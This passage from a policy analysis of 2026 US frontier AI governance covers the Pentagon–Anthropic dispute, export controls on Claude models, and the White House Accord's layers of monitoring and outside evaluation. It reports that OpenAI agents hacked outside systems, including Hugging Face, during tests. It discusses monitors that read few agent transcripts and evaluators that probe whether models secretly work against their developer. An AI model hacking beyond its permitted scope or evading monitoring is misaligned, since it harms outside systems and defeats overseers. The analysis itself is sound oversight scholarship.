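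Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, so they count as one source. But people with very different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the system "soft compliance" in Gao's report, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

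The administration rejects the charge. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios in response to its report that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. The official added that companies alone decide on timing and scope. Axios' source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, which is some evidence that Anthropic's treatment did not frighten OpenAI into cooperating.

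The order's text only partly supports the administration. Trump states in it that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for one, but they can still use other laws, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers. A company that declines a review breaks no rule, but the order doesn't protect it from export controls imposed the following week.

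Just Security, another legal publication, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Courts offer less protection against informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request has no government decision to challenge, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Informal control can therefore be harder to contest than a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal.

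The order leaves room for abuse. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a White House that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats. A more ordinary danger is that officials could delay one company's model for two weeks while a competitor's goes on sale.

"Licensing" fairly describes what OpenAI went through in June and July, but one release does not establish how the system generally works. The best evidence for the administration would be a company that refused a request, released its model and suffered no penalty. Conner also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do this, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Bills already before Congress would address parts of this proposal.

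### Outside checks on the NSA

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) accepts the order's aims and focuses on improving the evidence behind decisions made under it. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

Liu would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work those partners do, so that a bank or power company could tell whether it qualifies.

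The second proposal would cost almost nothing and would make favouritism easier to spot. The first would take time and money, as Liu concedes. It would also make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government, because the Pentagon sponsors many of these centres. The assessors could catch a badly designed test more easily than resist political pressure. Neither change alone would extend the review beyond hacking. Representative Lori Trahan wants a larger change. She told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

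### A Chinese military newspaper's reading

China National Defense News published Wang Daning's analysis of the order on 15 June, before the GPT-5.6 preview. Much of it would be familiar to American critics. Wang describes the order as a compromise between innovation and security and predicts that voluntary standards could become mandatory. He also repeats the Council on Foreign Relations' doubts about whether classified tests can keep up with changing models. He misstates the 30 days as a period after release in one place but gives it correctly elsewhere.

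Wang is more suspicious of the order's purpose. He writes that it gives federal agencies, especially the NSA, a regular way to get frontier models early, and that it is meant to build a new "AI military-industrial complex". He sees the choice of trusted partners as an attempt to export American standards through a small, closed group. He pays much less attention to the possibility that early testing would keep dangerous hacking tools from criminals who would also attack China.

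One article in a military newspaper, which has reason to present American policy as aggressive, doesn't establish what Chinese leaders think. But the suspicion has a basis in the order's design. An agency that hacks foreign networks decides which models are best at hacking, and the government can have those models for a month before anyone else outside the company. A civilian tester such as CAISI could do much of the same work and give Beijing less cause for alarm, though it would still have to share its findings with the NSA for the United States to use the month to defend itself.

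## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

Executive Order 14409 relies on companies' cooperation, but twice in 2026 the government used compulsory powers against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon declared the company a security risk and ordered its models out of military systems. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Both disputes test premise 3, that the models must be domestic. The usual argument for this premise is that a foreign supplier might refuse service or its government might cut it off. Yet Anthropic is an American company, and in 2026 it refused terms the US government wanted and had its customers cut off by that government.

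### What the Pentagon demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. In autumn 2025 officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Neither side disputes these facts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

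Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would mean that a lawful use could still be an abuse.

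On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy could sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Anthropic is a likely saboteur and the second that it is an essential supplier.

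Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work a day later. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only work on national security systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, by early September. Lawfare knew of no domestic company that had received such a designation before.

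### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. His main example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

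Michael also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time to request exceptions to its rules. If his account is accurate, this was a serious problem, because commanders would not want to call a supplier during a battle. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

The technical evidence contradicted the fear of a sudden shutdown. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or turn it off. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was updates, because Anthropic could train a future version to fail or refuse. This argument is stronger, because the Pentagon will want each new version. But it applies to any AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude itself was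 no riskier than other "black box" models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each version before using it.

Michael further weakened his case on 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

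| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on Pentagon purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
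| Did the government punish protected speech? | Yes | No |

The appeals court's ruling rested on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", that the law covers deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

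Both courts could be right about the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two judges disagreed about the government's motive. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding their relationship, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them.

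Katsas' timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic, which no reading of section 3252 allows. A failed negotiation is a reason to stop buying Claude, but the wider ban looks much more like punishment.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.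 The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can meanwhile keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

### Who should set limits on military use

One argument for the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and even a well-meant veto could lead to deaths if a commander and a supplier read a contract differently. If every AI company wrote its own limits, the rules for a military operation would depend on which company's model the unit was using. Even if a company's current restrictions are good, it could later use the same power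 to impose harmful ones.

The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful", because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review their decision for years. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore gives much of the choice to one branch of government, and Congress may never have considered a particular use.

The argument for the developer is partly that Anthropic has tested Claude more than any customer has and knows better where it fails. The argument also rests on ordinary commercial freedom. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer argues that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it.

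The two restrictions call for different responses. Whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is a technical question, so the Pentagon should take a developer's warning seriously, as it would a crane maker's load limit. It can also run its own tests, and the warning may no longer apply once models improve. Mass surveillance is a political question. Congress could settle it with a statute that binds every agency and supplier. Anthropic's contract limits only the use of Claude, so an official can turn to another company's model for a use the contract forbids.

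On military use, the elected government therefore has the better claim to the final say. But that claim justifies only ending the contract, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. Treating the company as a potential saboteur goes further and affects every other supplier. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly complains of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, so its complaint is unsurprising, but a company with many private customers could reasonably decide that military work isn't worth the risk.

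### What domestic status gave each side

Being American made Anthropic easier for the government to command, since the threat to use the Defense Production Act would have been far less useful against a company in Paris or Seoul. Its nationality also gave it better legal defences. Lin observed that section 3252 omits the usual procedural protections, presumably because Congress expected the government to use it against hostile foreigners who have no right to due process. Anthropic has that right and used it to win in California.

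Neither of these made the Pentagon's supply of AI dependable, but competition among American suppliers did more to secure it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI's agreement soon confirmed it. Such competition makes premise 3 fairly easy to defend for a state with several frontier developers. A state with only one would be much more exposed to a refusal, even from a domestic developer.

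The dispute could also have damaged the American lead in AI. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. That comparison is sensible for an emergency motion, but it leaves out the effect on the American lead. Frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop, and in December Anthropic had the highest-ranked model in the world.

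The government also had trouble doing without Anthropic. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview by the time the appeals court ruled in April, and news reports cited in Lin's order said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model around then. Different agencies may have had different needs, but the government was treating Anthropic as both a threat and a partner in defending its networks.

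### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for selected cybersecurity users. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

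This was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Sending one is much quicker than publishing a rule for a whole industry. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) gives the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and calls the letter the law's first use against a commercial AI model. Digital Applied is a company blog, but its account is consistent with Commerce's later letter saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

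US export law can apply to sharing technology within the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague, the law can treat that as an export to India, known as a *deemed export*. The June letter therefore covered foreign tourists, students and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because that was the way to be sure of complying with the US government's order. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear. A company that sells AI over the internet usually has a customer's email address and payment details, neither of which proves citizenship. A business account is even harder to check, since hundreds of employees may share it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude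 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

In late June the government let Anthropic partially redeploy Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

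It is less clear what had changed. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that description is vague. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports one visible difference, that Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including programming and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. That may be a side effect of stricter safeguards against hacking, since a filter that blocks dangerous programming requests will also block harmless ones.

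The controls may have been justified. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic, accepts that another administration might have done the same, but argues that a government already fighting Anthropic in court had given the public little reason to trust its motives. If the models did pose a danger, domestic development had an advantage. The government got two frontier models off the market within hours, which nobody can do with Kimi once its weights are public.

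But although the government used a rule about foreigners, Americans lost access too. A security team in Ohio that had started using Fable 5 to check its software had to go back to a weaker model, while hackers could still use whatever they had downloaded. Chinese companies could probably still rent banned chips abroad at the time, so for part of June a Chinese lab may have had easier access to restricted American hardware than a British hospital had to Fable 5.

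### What allies learned in June

Foreign customers got no warning, and the order made no exception for allies, so Japanese banks were barred from using Fable 5 just as Chinese banks were. The practical harm was probably modest, because the model had been on sale for only three days and the order did not cover older Claude models. The harm would have been much greater if the government had cut off a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year.

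No contract could have protected these customers in June, because American law forbade Anthropic from serving them even though it wanted to. Allied governments had worried for years about depending on American technology companies, but this time the obstacle was the US government. That strengthens the case for domestic models in the many countries without a frontier developer, and three of them had already begun to act on it in different ways.

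South Korea is trying to build its own models from scratch. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, for a contest with a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million). The ministry wanted models at least 95% as good as the world's best, and planned to eliminate teams until two remained in 2027. In January 2026 LG's model ranked first, and the ministry dropped Naver's team because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government.

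Britain has spent mainly on computing power and expertise. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 argued that the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and proposed a 20-fold increase in public research computing by 2030. The government opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, that July, and has promised up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. None of this has produced a British-owned frontier model. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, so the US government could probably restrict Gemini much as it restricted Fable.

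France has relied on a private company, Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That December, Mistral released the weights of its Large 3 model, which it had trained on 3,000 Nvidia chips. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled systems. Because Large 3's weights are public, other governments can run the model on the same terms.

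The number of chips gives a rough idea of what each country could train. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models. If each chip performs like an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed, that much computing would take:

| System | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's training system for Large 3 | 3,000 | 32 months |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 18 months |
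| South Korean government's planned supply | 50,000 | 2 months |

South Korea's new chips should be faster than H100s, so its figure is probably too high. The comparison is encouraging for countries of its size, because it suggests they could carry out one large training run. But it leaves out the experiments and secret methods behind each American model, so a country with enough chips could still end up a year behind.

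### Leading, owning or renting

Most states can't lead frontier AI development, and they don't need to. A health service that uses AI to summarise medical records gains little from the best model in the world, but it could be in serious trouble if it suddenly lost access to its model. For such work, a model six or even 12 months behind is good enough, provided that nobody abroad can turn it off.

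A country can have a good-enough model without training one. Running downloaded open weights costs far less than South Korea's contest, and a model run this way would have kept working throughout June. But Moonshot or Mistral could stop publishing their weights. A domestic team that can train a decent model is partly insurance against that, and it can also check foreign models for the government.

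Even South Korea's approach leaves it dependent on American chips, but losing access to chips is a slower problem than losing access to a model. If Washington cuts off supply, a customer that rents a model over the internet loses it the same evening, while chips already in a data centre keep working, so the country has time to find other suppliers or negotiate.

Hacking is the main exception to "good enough", because being six months behind could leave a country's networks open to attackers with better models. Allies therefore need access to frontier models to defend their networks, and some have it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, at least partly because it has staff skilled at such tests. Such expertise costs less than a frontier model and gives American companies a reason to share theirs. It does not guarantee access, because an order like the one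 in June would also bar British testers.

A dependable guarantee would have to come from the US government, and it would be stronger if the ally held a copy of the model. The Pentagon already runs a fixed copy of Claude on its systems, which Anthropic cannot alter or shut down despite their dispute. If South Korea's cyber defence agency held a copy on the same terms, Washington could withhold the next version but could not remotely switch off the current one. American officials would worry about theft, so they would probably offer this only to a few close allies with very secure data centres. Other countries would be better off using open-weight models for essential services and rented American models for work that can stop for three weeks.

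## The White House Accord and oversight by companies themselves

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the main American attempt to have AI companies oversee themselves. Anthropic's chief executive signed it with President Trump at the White House four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk. The accord tests premise 4 in its least burdensome form. If companies can contain the risks with their own controls and with auditors they choose, the country can do without slow government reviews and keep nearly all of its lead.

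### What the companies signed

Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one of signatures. Six executives signed with him: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon makes the best American open-weight model.

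webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text and says that it "mandates" four layers of controls, but that is the reporter's word. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord says companies should establish the layers, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its firmest sentence is that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The signatories add that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

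*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and credited Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also quotes him as saying that if the companies and the president do this right, "we can win safely". That quote is a fair summary of premise 4.

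All six companies had made safety promises before. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia told President Biden's White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, and xAI signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The accord is more specific than those promises about who inside each company, up to the board, has to check that the precautions work.

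### The four layers

In the accord, companies first promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They also promise to ensure that the models do not get into computer systems in unintended ways, a response to the agent incidents of that summer. If monitoring worked well, companies would have a record of every training run and test, including each alarm, who looked at it and what they did. The most likely failure is that some runs or tests would go unmonitored. OpenAI already had monitoring software when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but had not used it on the tests that led to the attack. A company could still interpret "training and deployment" as excluding such tests.

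An internal team then has to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. It could stage a harmless break-in during a training run and time how long the alarm takes to reach a person who can stop the run. It should list any faults, with a named person responsible for fixing each one and a deadline. The accord calls for an "empowered" team but doesn't list any powers, and the team is of little use if managers can ignore it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

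The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator. An auditor compares a company's practice with a written standard, while an evaluator runs tests and forms a judgement. Evaluators suit AI better for now, because few standards exist. Either should sign an opinion that states whether the controls work and what the company did not let them see. But under the accord, the opinion need only cover whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company plans to read one agent transcript in a thousand and does so, an evaluator could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, although nobody reads the other 999. The company also chooses the evaluator and can choose a more agreeable one next year.

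Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them. An effective committee would meet the evaluator without executives present, and its minutes would show an occasional decision that cost money, such as a postponed launch. Directors can fail because they don't understand the reports or because they have too little power over the person running the company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay releases, but this was little help in 2026, when the company's agents did their damage before any release.

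### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no deadlines, so a company that waits until 2028 to appoint its first evaluator would still comply. It has no penalties either. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit could face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors, but a promise of "robust" controls is too vague to prove false.

The accord also does not say what qualifies someone as an evaluator or how much the company must show them. Reports go to the board committee, and the company need not publish them, although the signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence. The accord gives nobody the power to halt a training run or a release. The committee must make sure that problems get fixed, but it could let the company fix them after launch.

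Some of these gaps reflect how new the work is. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published 11 days before the signing, acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators working inside AI companies should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could help, although antitrust law gives competitors reason to be careful about agreeing to delay products. Other omissions are harder to excuse, because the companies could have set a date for appointing evaluators and promised to name them without waiting for better science.

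### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on outside evaluation comes from a project that began before the accord. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

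METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own index of model capability, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

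METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the authority to require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed, but it had no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

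Readers therefore have to take much of the verdict on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. Mowshowitz may be right, but outsiders can't check this, including Tadepalli, who thinks AI explains much less of the acceleration than METR believes.

The redactions expose a conflict within premise 4. Secrecy helps protect the American lead, because Moonshot could learn from whatever METR published about how Anthropic speeds up its research, but it also makes the oversight less convincing. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

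METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

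The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording understated the acceleration and made a close judgment sound settled, which only someone with the private report could have caught.

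It was METR's second serious criticism of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic deserves credit for giving a critic more access afterwards. But METR published its review of the August report 113 days after the date of the models it covered, by which time Anthropic had released newer ones. METR also studied the pace of research, whereas evaluators under the accord are meant to assess whether a company's controls work. The assessment shows that outsiders can gain access to a frontier company and publish unwelcome findings, but it gives little indication of whether they could prevent an accident.

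### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers

Two older American industries have relied on self-regulation for decades. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams regularly inspect and grade every U.S. nuclear power plant. The grades are confidential, but company heads see one another's, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Another accident could have ruined the whole industry, so each operator had reason to care how the others ran their plants.

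Pressure from other operators was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left.

Unlike AI companies, most nuclear operators were also regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling one another how to prevent a fault, and they could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers. Anthropic's redactions show how much less willing competitors are to share what they know.

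Stockbrokers are a closer comparison because they compete with one another. A 1938 law let them police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Today almost any firm that sells securities to the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine a firm or ban a broker from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop dealers from keeping trading costs artificially high on the Nasdaq market, and required it to commit $100 million over five years to better enforcement.

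| | Nuclear operators | Stockbrokers | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the companies | INPO | FINRA | An evaluator each company chooses |
| Can a company stay out? | Not in practice | No | Yes |
| Penalties within the scheme | Bad grades, dearer insurance | Fines and bans | None |
| Government power behind it | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC can overrule FINRA and punish firms | None specified |

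Both older schemes work because companies can't withdraw and a government agency can act when the private body fails. The US government has power over AI companies. In June, for example, export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market. But the accord does not connect that power to an evaluator's findings, so a company that ignores a bad report has no particular reason to expect the government to act.

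The nuclear scheme also offers a possible way around redactions. INPO keeps its inspection reports from the public, but NRC staff can read them. CAISI, which already tests models under agreements with the companies, could likewise read evaluators' full reports. This would take no time away from development, and it would reveal nothing to Moonshot if CAISI kept the reports secure.

### What the companies have done since

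On 16 November, 48 days after the accord was signed, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of keeping its promises under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own monitors missed. Both projects are closer to what the accord describes than METR's study of Anthropic was, because they examine the safeguards themselves.

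OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction on employee accounts protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could keep an ignored warning out of the report if the only evidence is an engineer's account of a conversation.

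Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said evaluators would get the same access as employees. OpenAI cited the accord but not the earlier pledge, so the accord may have given it an easier standard to meet. Goodfire is also only loosely an independent evaluator, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

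*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) cited the accord and announced employee-like access for a METR team, but Anthropic had promised such access before the signing. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they examine. It has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This partnership raises a different worry because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not have to disclose whether they have chosen evaluators, or which ones.

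All of these companies face strong commercial pressure to move quickly. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At that value, an evaluator's report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $20 billion, so a company has much more reason to worry about the findings than about the evaluator's fee.

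Some of the pressure on companies favors safety. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", and a serious accident could hurt a company far more than a critical report. Huang argued at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". That is true in industries where customers can tell which products are safe. A hospital choosing between Claude and ChatGPT can compare their prices and try them out, but it can't tell whether anyone was watching the agents during training unless the companies publish their evaluators' findings.

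## Proposed laws to slow or license frontier development

A company that ignores the White House Accord faces no penalty. Several 2026 proposals would make oversight binding, with measures ranging from compulsory tests to a ban on superintelligence. They bear on premise 4 because American law can impose delays that no company would accept while its competitors kept going, but it does not bind Moonshot. They also bear on premise 5, because slowing down is the most direct way to make a race less dangerous.

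| Proposal | Trigger | What officials could do | What a developer risks | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
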